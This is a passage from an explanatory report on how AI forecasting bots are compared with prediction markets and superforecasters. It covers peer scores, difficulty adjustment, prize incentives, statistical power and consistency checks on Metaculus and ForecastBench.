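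Calibration doesn't show how hard the market is to beat, which depends heavily on the subject. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, found that Kalshi's prices predicted the next day's high temperature better than the best public forecast in six of seven American cities, with an error about 10% smaller overall. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple statistical baselines on infectious diseases. Karvetski, an employee of Good Judgment, argues in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that the company's superforecasters beat Polymarket on central bank decisions, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

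In sport, even a very good market can only slightly outperform a simple model. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a model that uses only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, and the market beat it by just 0.4 percentage points. This helps explain a result from ForecastGym, where the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on standard sports bets, which made up more than half of the test. Nearly all of the models' deficit came from other subjects and from cultural questions such as album sales and awards. A bot tested mostly on football could therefore seem as good as the market while being much worse at everything else.

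The price may also reflect fewer people than "crowd" suggests. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that about 3% of traders produce the site's accuracy. Some traders are now bots. The founder who told Alexander about his Kalshi winnings said that others with similar AIs were starting to compete for the same profits. As more AIs trade, comparing an AI with the market will increasingly mean comparing it with a mixture of people and other AIs.

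## Ranking forecasters: difficulty, missed questions and prizes

Competitors in a live test rarely answer the same set of questions. Some bots join late, others crash for a day, and an ongoing test such as ForecastBench has to compare forecasts from this year's models with forecasts made two years ago. Raw average scores are misleading because they partly reflect how hard each competitor's questions were.

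In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) reports a backtest on ForecastBench questions in which question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. Murphy's bot averaged 73.3 on a 100-point scale across two sets of questions, while xAI's Grok 4.20 averaged 70.5 but answered only the first set. On that set, Murphy's bot averaged 71.9, which halves the gap to 1.4 points, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

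Raw averages also give forecasters a reason to avoid hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because the best score she can expect on it is worse than 0.16. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen her average however the question resolved.

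### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus deals with difficulty by comparing forecasters question by question. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, then

peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p for all the other forecasters).

If a question is so easy that everyone forecasts 97%, everyone's peer score is zero. Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so one forecaster can score above zero only if another scores below it.

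With two competitors, the formula reduces to the head-to-head score, 100 × ln(a/b), where a is the probability the forecaster being scored gave to what happened and b is the probability the opponent gave. Suppose a bot gives Yes a 60% chance and a Pro Forecaster gives it 75%. The bot scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22, if the answer is Yes, and 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47, if it is No. The bot gains more from a No than it loses from a Yes because both forecasters thought No less likely. If such events happen 75% of the time, the bot loses about 5 points per question on average, and if they happen 60% of the time, it gains about 5.

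Forecasters on the main Metaculus site can update their forecasts while a question is open, and the platform averages their scores over that period. Its bot tournaments instead use spot peer scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, in this case when the question closes.

Averaging scores over time can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs if questions settle early. In 2021 Good Judgment Open, a public platform from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, averaged scores only up to the day of settlement. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, on a question that otherwise settles as No after a year. If the event happens, the early forecast determines the whole score, but if it doesn't, that forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A forecaster who believes 10% gets the best expected score by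 reporting 74% for the first two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the time after an early settlement as zero. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the original IARPA tournament, but the other participants voted not to correct it.

A peer score also depends on how skilled the rivals are. The human crowd's average peer score on the main site is 14.8, but Metaculus warns that the same score in a bot tournament means something different because the competitors differ in skill. If one of 100 rivals gives the outcome that occurs a probability of 0.1% instead of 60%, everyone else who forecast that question gains about 6 points, while bots that skipped it gain nothing.

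### Skipped questions

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores and gives zero for a missed question. A bot that gets lucky on five questions and skips the rest can have a superb average, but its total will be small. Dividing totals by averages shows how much this mattered in Spring 2026:

| Rank | Bot | Total score | Average score | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.3 | 290 |
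| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.3 | 228 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 4,002 | 13.5 | 297 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 3,942 | 16.0 | 246 |

Under Metaculus' general tournament rules, prize shares are proportional to the square of the total score, and a negative total earns nothing. Preseen-Atlas would therefore earn about 1.6 times as much as Preseen-Chestnut if both had the same average score.

The rule gives a bot maker reason to answer every question on which the bot is likely to beat its average rival, but also to skip those on which it is likely to do worse. For example, a maker who knows that a bot handles numeric questions badly can improve its total by skipping them.

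Summing scores also rewards forecasters for copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about instead of leaving them blank. If three rivals say 50%, 60% and 75%, a fourth forecaster who submits their average, about 62%, earns 1.4 points if the answer is Yes and 4.0 if it is No. The average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and Sempere and Lawsen prove the equivalent result for the Brier score. Metaculus has prevented such copying by giving bots the questions before it reveals the human crowd's forecast.

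ForecastBench originally required every model to answer every question. If a market forecast was missing, Karger and colleagues filled in the crowd forecast from the due date, so that nobody would gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the markets' websites. They acknowledged that some would find this too generous. Since most entries do worse than the market, a bot could have improved its score by leaving all the market questions blank. By August 2026, according to Dominus, a model needed forecasts on 95% of questions to be listed, and the organizers filled the gaps with 50%. The market's average Brier score was about 0.077, so a bot that left a market question blank would score about 0.17 worse on it, on average, than one that copied the price.

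### Linking forecasters who never met

Filling gaps does not help when two forecasters have no questions in common. For these cases, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, outlines the method. It estimates how hard each question was, then penalizes a forecaster less for a poor score on a hard question and gives less credit for a good score on an easy one.

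For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, a standard statistical method that treats each score as a sum:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance.

A computer finds the effects that best fit all the scores at once. Each adjusted score is the original score minus the question's effect, plus the average question effect.

This can connect forecasters who answered no questions in common. For example, if superforecasters and an old model answer one set of questions, and a year later the old model and a new model answer another, the new model can be compared with the superforecasters through the old model.

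| Forecaster | First set | Second set | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – | 0.12 |
| Old model | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| New model | – | 0.15 | 0.13 |

In the raw scores, the superforecasters lead the new model by 0.05. But the old model did 0.04 worse on the second set, so the method treats the second set as 0.04 harder. After adjustment, the lead is only 0.01.

The result depends on the old model being equally good both times. If half of its decline came from its knowledge going out of date, the second set was only 0.02 harder and the superforecasters' true lead is 0.03. The institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Each link in the chain of models also adds sampling error. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters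 of July 2024, so the comparison between them is extrapolated entirely through models released in between, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same point about later models, but calls the adjustment a serious attempt at a real problem.

For market questions in the main ranking, the market's Brier score replaces the question's effect, so the market provides the link. Both versions assume that extra difficulty raises every forecaster's Brier score by the same amount. Dominus tested this on 423,396 market forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score rose by 0.10, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067. Forecasters therefore look better, relative to the market, on questions where the market scored worse. This could bias comparisons between forecasters who answered different mixes of questions, but when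 Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix, their result changed by only 0.0006.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler alternative, subtracting each question's average Brier score, across all the systems that answered it, from each system's score. In the example above, that would put the superforecasters 0.005 ahead of the new model instead of 0.01, because the average on each set depends on who took part. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a more elaborate method from the statistics of school exams, which estimates each forecaster's expertise together with the features of each event, including how sharply it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

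The institute tested its method on simulated tournaments where it knew the true ranking. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Simulations can show that a method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but real forecasters may violate those assumptions in ways the designers did not simulate.

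### The Brier Index

In March 2026 ForecastBench began to publish its results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster who always says 50% therefore scores 50, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 0. A Brier score of 0.103, the best for any model at the time, becomes 67.9. The index is easy to mistake for the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time, but has an index of only 51.

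The developers first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. With ten independent questions, the best forecast to report is already very close to what the forecaster believes. ForecastBench converts scores only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the change did not affect its rankings.

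Index values from different dates are not comparable. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its questions to the adjusted score before taking the square root, and that average changes as questions settle. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Their forecasts and their lead over the market in Brier points had not changed, but average difficulty had risen by 37%. Their lead on the index also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3.

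### How prizes reward gambling

Proper scores encourage honesty when forecasters want the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by taking risks. For example, if a tournament's ten questions all depend on one election, which either candidate is equally likely to win, an honest forecaster says 50% each time and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler picks a candidate and gives 99% to every outcome that would follow from that candidate's victory. The gambler scores 0.0001 if the candidate wins and 0.98 if not. The gambler's expected score of 0.49 is far worse than the honest forecaster's, yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler backs the other candidate, the honest forecaster never finishes first.

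Forecasters face the same temptation with a single question. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

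Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much a skilled forecaster could gain by distorting forecasts. In a tournament with five numeric questions and 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for every question and reported it honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts raised that to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than any other group, while equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it less often than unskilled ones. These results depend on the assumed mix of players, but the advantage of distortion should shrink as questions are added, because luck then matters less. With numeric questions, the gain from distorting any one forecast had mostly disappeared by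 about ten questions.

Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 competition on Kaggle, a data science platform, to forecast an American college basketball tournament. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This kind of strategy distorts the forecasts and takes effort away from predicting the events.

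Metaculus reduces the temptation by dividing its prizes among many bots, and calls its system "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. Squaring the totals still favors risk to some extent. A bot with an equal chance of scoring 0 or 2,000 in total earns about twice as much on average as one certain to score 1,000. The effect is tiny for a leading bot over a whole season. The confidence interval for the Spring 2026 winner's total of 5,442 suggests that luck would typically move it by about 550 points. Doubling that variation would raise the expected prize by about 3%, and a 1.5% drop in the bot's average score would cancel the gain. A weak bot has more reason to gamble, because it loses no money by finishing far below zero. A company that sells forecasts may also value the publicity of first place more than a share of a $50,000 prize pool.

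Groups of related questions are the easiest to gamble on, and Metaculus gives some of them less weight. Without the weights, the same ten bots would still have led on the spring's bot-only questions, but eighth and tenth place would have been swapped.

Prizes also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that half of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on about 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. One of the ten said they had cut back on commenting, especially in tournaments with prize money.

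### Contests that make honesty pay

The simplest remedies are to ask more questions and to make every competitor answer all of them. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest keeping winners anonymous, so that they gain no fame from a lucky gamble, and paying groups for their joint accuracy, so that members benefit from sharing information. Another of their proposals is a prize lottery in which better forecasters get more tickets.

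Witkowski and colleagues prove that some randomness is unavoidable. A contest without it can only name one of a limited number of winners for each outcome, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities. Some false reports must therefore give exactly the same chance of winning as the honest one. Their own lottery, called ELF, gives each of n forecasters the following chance of winning on one question:

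1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the election example, with one honest forecaster and one gambler, the gambler's chance of winning is 62.5% if the chosen candidate wins and 13.5% if not. The average is 38%, compared with 50% in an ordinary contest. For several questions, ELF averages these chances, so honesty remains the best policy even when the questions are closely related.

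However, ELF often gives the prize to a forecaster other than the best one. In a field of n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect bot competing in a field of 173 would win at most 1.2% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. But with 173 bots and 297 questions, an average bot would win about 1.7 lotteries and a perfect one no more than about 3.4, so luck would still largely decide the prize. Both versions also require a score with fixed limits, which rules out the ordinary log score.

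### The luck of the leader

Even if every forecaster is honest, the leader's score probably overstates its skill, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The bot at the top of a long leaderboard is usually both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to the next set of questions.

The average scores of the top ten bots in Spring 2026 ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. If ten equally good bots had independent errors of that size, the best would typically appear 3.3 points better than it was, and the gap between first and last would be about 6.7 points, compared with the actual gap of 5.7. This calculation probably overstates the role of luck, because the bots all faced the same questions and their errors were not fully independent. Still, Metaculus concluded that none of the ten clearly stood out.

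A team can exploit the winner's curse by entering several versions of its bot and advertising the best result. Ten equally good versions would give it the same 3.3 points from luck, and 100 would give it more than 5. Versions that differ more offer more chances to be lucky, and a team with two entries could back both candidates in the election example. Readers can get a fairer picture by looking at all of a team's entries together. Preseen's two bots had almost identical averages, which is better evidence of skill than one high score picked from many.

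Sempere and Lawsen describe a cruder trick, in which a forecaster creates puppet accounts that make terrible forecasts on the questions she has answered. This lowers the average score that hers is compared with. Everyone else who answered those questions benefits too, so the trick works best on questions that few others have answered.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that ForecastBench has accepted outside entries every two weeks since late 2025. Some developers have several entries on the leaderboard. Of the 527 entries in Dominus' analysis, 437 were significantly worse than the market before any correction for multiple tests, leaving 90 that might be as accurate as the market. If all 90 were exactly as accurate, about two would appear significantly better by chance. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters' median were the two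 that did. If the 90 entries also had independent errors as large as Cassi's, the luckiest would typically lead by about 0.022, as Cassi's did.

One way to remove this bias is to choose the winner using one set of questions and score it on another. Metaculus does this when it compares bots with professionals. In Spring 2026 it picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not been asked, then combined those bots' forecasts on the shared questions. Luck that helped a bot qualify could not help it in the comparison, but this left only 99 scored questions for the comparison.

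## How many questions and how much time a verdict takes

Metaculus took about eight months to get a result from those 99 questions. It asked them between 7 January and 15 April 2026, the last outcomes were due by the end of May, and the analysis came out in September. The result was still too imprecise to show which side forecast better.

Live tests are slow and noisy, and organizers can usually reduce one problem only by making the other worse. Waiting for more questions to settle makes the measurement more precise, but the system tested is older by the time they publish.

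### Verdicts on superseded models

ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks and lists a system on its main leaderboard 50 days after the system's first forecasts. Bastani and colleagues chose that wait because they found that a reliable estimate takes about 50 days of forecasts. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a system joins a faster, preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have settled, typically after about ten days.

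Companies release new models faster than a season-long test can evaluate them. Nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey after the spring season had used GPT-5.4. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September, the same month the analysis appeared.

A late verdict still shows what the older systems could do, and newer ones will probably do at least as well, though that isn't certain. Among Metaculus' own bots, the one using GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points and the one using the older GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3, both at high reasoning effort. The confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-5.1 may not be better, but the scores show no improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

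The delay is a bigger problem for developers. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) calls live tournaments "the slowest feedback loop in AI". By the time a team learns whether a new prompt helped, the news, questions and rival bots have also changed, and nobody can rerun last season with the old prompt. FutureSearch therefore tests changes by replaying captured evidence, and uses live tournaments to confirm the results.

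### What 99 questions can show

In the spring comparison, the bots' average head-to-head score against the professionals was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. We can use these figures to calculate how many questions a clear verdict would have needed.

The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.98 standard errors each way, so the standard error is 3.62/1.98, or about 1.82 points. The standard error is the spread of the scores on individual questions divided by the square root of the number of questions, so the spread is 1.82 × √99, or about 18 points.

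Suppose an analyst uses the usual 5% threshold for significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The gap then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

questions needed = (2.8 × spread / true gap)².

| True gap in head-to-head points | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 questions | Chance of detecting it in one season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1,650 | 17 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 410 | 4 | 27% |
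| 5 | 100 | 1 | 78% |

A gap of 5 points is large. A bot would lose that much on average if it said 60% for events that happen 75% of the time. If it said 68% for them, it would lose roughly 1.2 points, about the gap Metaculus measured. With three seasons a year, confirming a gap that small would take more than five years. By then bot makers would have replaced their models many times, so there would no longer be a single gap to measure.

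The calculation assumes that the spread stays at 18 points. It was much larger in the second quarter of 2025, when an interval from −28.63 to −11.41 over 93 questions implies a spread of about 42 points. At that spread, detecting even a 5-point gap would take about 550 questions. The calculation also assumes that no single question dominates the average. In 2024 one Metaculus bot gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award and lost 383 points when the song won. A miss like that would move an average over 99 questions by nearly 4 points, three times the measured gap. Taking the median of ten bots, as Metaculus did for its bot team, makes such misses much less likely.

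Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates contests between a forecaster who always knows the true probabilities and one who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of contests with 50 questions. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

Finding the best forecaster in a crowd is harder still. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker ones happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When even the best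 had typical errors of 15 points, better forecasters did win more often. Aldous acknowledges that the model treats forecasters' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err together.

### When many questions count as few

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, but real questions are often linked. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular strain of mpox by the end of the year. Most of the answers would be Yes if the disease spread widely and No if it stayed contained. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* concludes that such a set is worth more than one question but fewer than 15.

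Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then

effective number = number of questions / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

If the spring's 99 questions had come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would have provided about as much information as 62 independent questions, and the confidence interval should have been about a quarter wider. The relevant correlation is between the differences in forecasters' scores, not between the outcomes. If two forecasters give identical probabilities for all 15 countries, their scores will be identical even if an epidemic affects every country.

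Metaculus gives related questions lower weights to correct for this. In a group of N logically related questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Three questions count for 0.5 each, or 1.5 together, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count for about six together. A question asked for the second time gets a weight of one half. Metaculus then uses the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions to calculate the standard error, which makes the interval wider.

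About 60% of the questions in Metaculus' first bot tournament had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights changed the ranking considerably. Partway through the tournament, one bot that had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms ranked 13th without weights and sixth with them. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of judgment and do not capture every link between questions. In the spring of 2026, all 99 questions in the comparison with professionals had a weight of 1, so the published interval does not account for links among them.

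Weighting small groups of questions cannot help when one event affects most of the test. In the earlier example of ten questions that all depended on one election, a gambler who backed a candidate beat the honest forecaster half the time. Ten thousand such questions would not change that, because they would all still depend on one election. A war or a stock market crash can link questions in the same way.

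Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, each with new forecast and settlement dates, so that the outcome of each big event is uncertain in only one period. This reduces the noise but further delays the verdict.

Analysts also use resampling, or bootstrapping, as Dominus did for ForecastBench. This avoids assuming that scores follow a bell curve, but it can give false confidence when there are few questions. For a bot whose questions had a total weight of only five, Metaculus got an interval from −4 to 10 by resampling and from −115 to 130 with a standard t-test, and it adopted the t-test as the more cautious method. Resampling questions one at a time also ignores the links between them. Analysts can preserve those links by resampling whole groups of related questions, but this can't show what would have happened after a different election result.

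### Why a missing difference is not a tie

If the bots and professionals had been equally accurate in the spring, the professionals would still have led by 1.25 points or more about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a true professional lead of 3 or 4 points, both of which are inside the interval. Metaculus warns that the outcome "should not be confused with a tie".

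Counting the questions each side won does show a difference. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, although many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the two teams were not interchangeable, although the average score is a better measure of accuracy because it accounts for the size of each miss.

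To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an analyst needs an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger one, usually by requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin. For the spring comparison, that interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3.

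The analyst therefore has to set the margin before seeing the results. In 2024 Metaculus argued for committing to the whole method of analysis in advance, because people who know the results can usually find a scoring method that supports the outcome they prefer. Narrower margins require more questions. Even if two teams are equal and the spread is 18 points, an 80% chance of passing requires about 110 questions with a margin of 5 points, 700 with a margin of 2, and 1,800 with a margin of 1.25.

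The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values are 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the data do not rule out equal accuracy, but neither would a very small test. More AI forecasts can reduce only part of the uncertainty, because half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on a fixed set of 57 settled market questions from 2024.

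### Quick rounds and early rankings

MiniBench's rounds take only two weeks, but their 60 questions are too few for a precise score. The winner of the spring tournament had an average peer score of 18.9 over 288 questions, with an interval from 15.2 to 22.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. With 60 questions, the interval would extend about 8 points each way, more than the 5.7-point range of the spring top ten's averages. Metaculus expects MiniBench to be "slightly noisier" because its questions are automated, but the small number of questions probably matters more.

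A single round can therefore expose a broken bot but not rank the good ones. A year of rounds would supply about 1,560 questions, enough for much finer comparisons if the bots stayed the same. Some evidence suggests that success in a MiniBench carries over to other tournaments, but it comes from only one bot, and the company that built the bot chose to publicize the result. FutureSearch's bot won one MiniBench against 130 others and was also leading the summer tournament when the company reported the win.

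Automatically written questions give more precision within a single round. When FutureSearch resampled its set of 1,499 questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 came second about 99% of the time. But their Brier scores differed by 0.015, a wide gap between leading models. The questions also came from one autumn's news, and resampling them cannot show whether the ranking would hold in another season.

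Closer rivals are much harder to tell apart. On about 1,900 past questions, FutureSearch found a difference of 0.0005 between bots using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with a p-value of 0.85. If that difference is real, confirming it would take around 400,000 questions, and few people would care about a difference so small. But some gaps too small to detect in 100 questions do matter, which a reader had asked about in a comment on Metaculus' simulation. FutureSearch notes that a lasting edge of 0.01 in Brier score can decide whether a trader should buy or sell. By the same method, detecting an edge of that size between its own bot and its closest rival takes about 330 questions.

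Organizers can also publish rankings before all the questions have settled, but this can favor the wrong forecasters. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance. A No can't be confirmed until the decade is over, so the two or so questions that settle in the first year all come out Yes. Until the tenth year, a forecaster who said 50% every time will lead one who correctly said 20%. In 2024, Metaculus addressed this by leaving questions out of its analysis until their scheduled settlement date.

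In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues provisionally score forecasts on open market questions against the current crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd. If the crowd says 70% and a bot says 40%, the bot's provisional score is 0.09, while a bot that copies the crowd gets a perfect score of 0. If the event then doesn't happen, the first bot's final score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.49.

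The preliminary leaderboard uses only dataset questions, whose outcomes are available on fixed dates. The Forecasting Research Institute says its stability analysis suggests these early results are robust. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard, and by mid-April only one still did. Both accounts could be right, because the general order of a long list can be stable while several models close to the superforecasters' score move above or below it.

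The 225 questions needed for a preliminary rank may also provide less information than 225 independent questions would. Many settle at about the same time, and if the five data sources contribute equally, about a fifth concern whether a particular share price will rise. If the whole stock market fell that week, most of those would settle as No, which would help whichever forecaster happened to be more pessimistic. A ranking based only on data series is also a poor guide to how a system will do on market questions.

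### Checking forecasts against each other

Researchers can also test a forecaster before any outcome is known, by checking whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. If a bot gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Such checks take hours instead of months and work equally well for questions that will not resolve for years.

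Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten rules of this kind. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's own probabilities. For a forecaster who gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the violation is

−2 ln(√(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b)).

The measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but this pair gives about 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%.

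The researchers applied the checks to eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on events after their training cutoffs. A correlation of 1 would mean that forecasters were less accurate in exact proportion to how inconsistent they were.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, questions written from news |
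|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities fit together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check was the most useful. If a bot gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 40% chance of being signed by the president if it passes, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. The ten checks combined predicted accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that stronger models do better at most things. A different way of measuring violations raised the combined correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, similarly found that people's intelligence, measured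 beforehand, consistently predicted their forecasting accuracy.

A bot can also easily pass consistency checks without forecasting accurately. One that always answers 50% passes several of them. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy some of the rules, it became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass the checks could therefore make them useless as a measure of accuracy.

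FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that leading models now rarely break such rules outright, and describes a broader check. Suppose a bot gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. The two forecasts are logically compatible, but they imply that any such invasion would very likely be of Austria. FutureSearch has a language model look for implausible combinations like this and revise the forecasts, then measures how far the probabilities moved.

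Across nine bots and 1,430 questions, the ranking by this measure of consistency correlated at 0.85 with the ranking by accuracy. The most consistent bot, whose forecasts needed revisions averaging 0.96 percentage points per question, was also the most accurate. The least consistent needed revisions averaging 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Differences between bots were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs on this measure, compared with 22 on the Brier score.

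The measure can separate more pairs without being a better guide to accuracy, because it may be measuring something else more precisely. The revisions depend on the reviewing model's own beliefs, so a bot may score well partly because it agrees with the reviewer. The revisions improved all nine bots' Brier scores, by up to 0.003, as expected if the reviewer were correcting forecasts with its own knowledge as well as removing contradictions. If so, the measure will become less useful for bots that forecast better than the reviewer, because it will count their disagreements with the reviewer as inconsistencies.

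## AI systems against superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says it is the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters. All of its published superforecaster scores come from a single round in July 2024, so each new AI system is compared with the same two-year-old human forecasts.

### The human baseline

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and drew 200 questions for them from the 1,000 they gave the language models. They left out the paired questions because experts' time is expensive. Of the 200, 90 came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and 110 from data series.

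The superforecasters had nine days, and each began by working alone on 20 randomly chosen questions. About halfway through, the researchers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions, and answer questions beyond their original 20. Every question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average. The original assignments would have supplied only about four per question, so roughly half of the forecasts were probably extra ones added in the group stage.

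For comparison, Karger and colleagues surveyed 500 members of the public, recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that finds participants for research studies. Each person spent about an hour on 20 questions, and each question received an average of 49 forecasts.

The leaderboard scores each group's median forecast, which is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast. For example, three superforecasters might give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, while the median forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.517 and the median scores 0.49. In both cases the median scores 0.027 better than the individuals' average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This difference is about as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model in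 2024.

Having only about eight superforecasters is also less of a handicap than it may seem. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a comparison of prediction markets and forecasting polls, found that small crowds of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger crowds of ordinary ones. On ForecastBench, the median forecast of about eight superforecasters easily beat that of about 49 members of the public.

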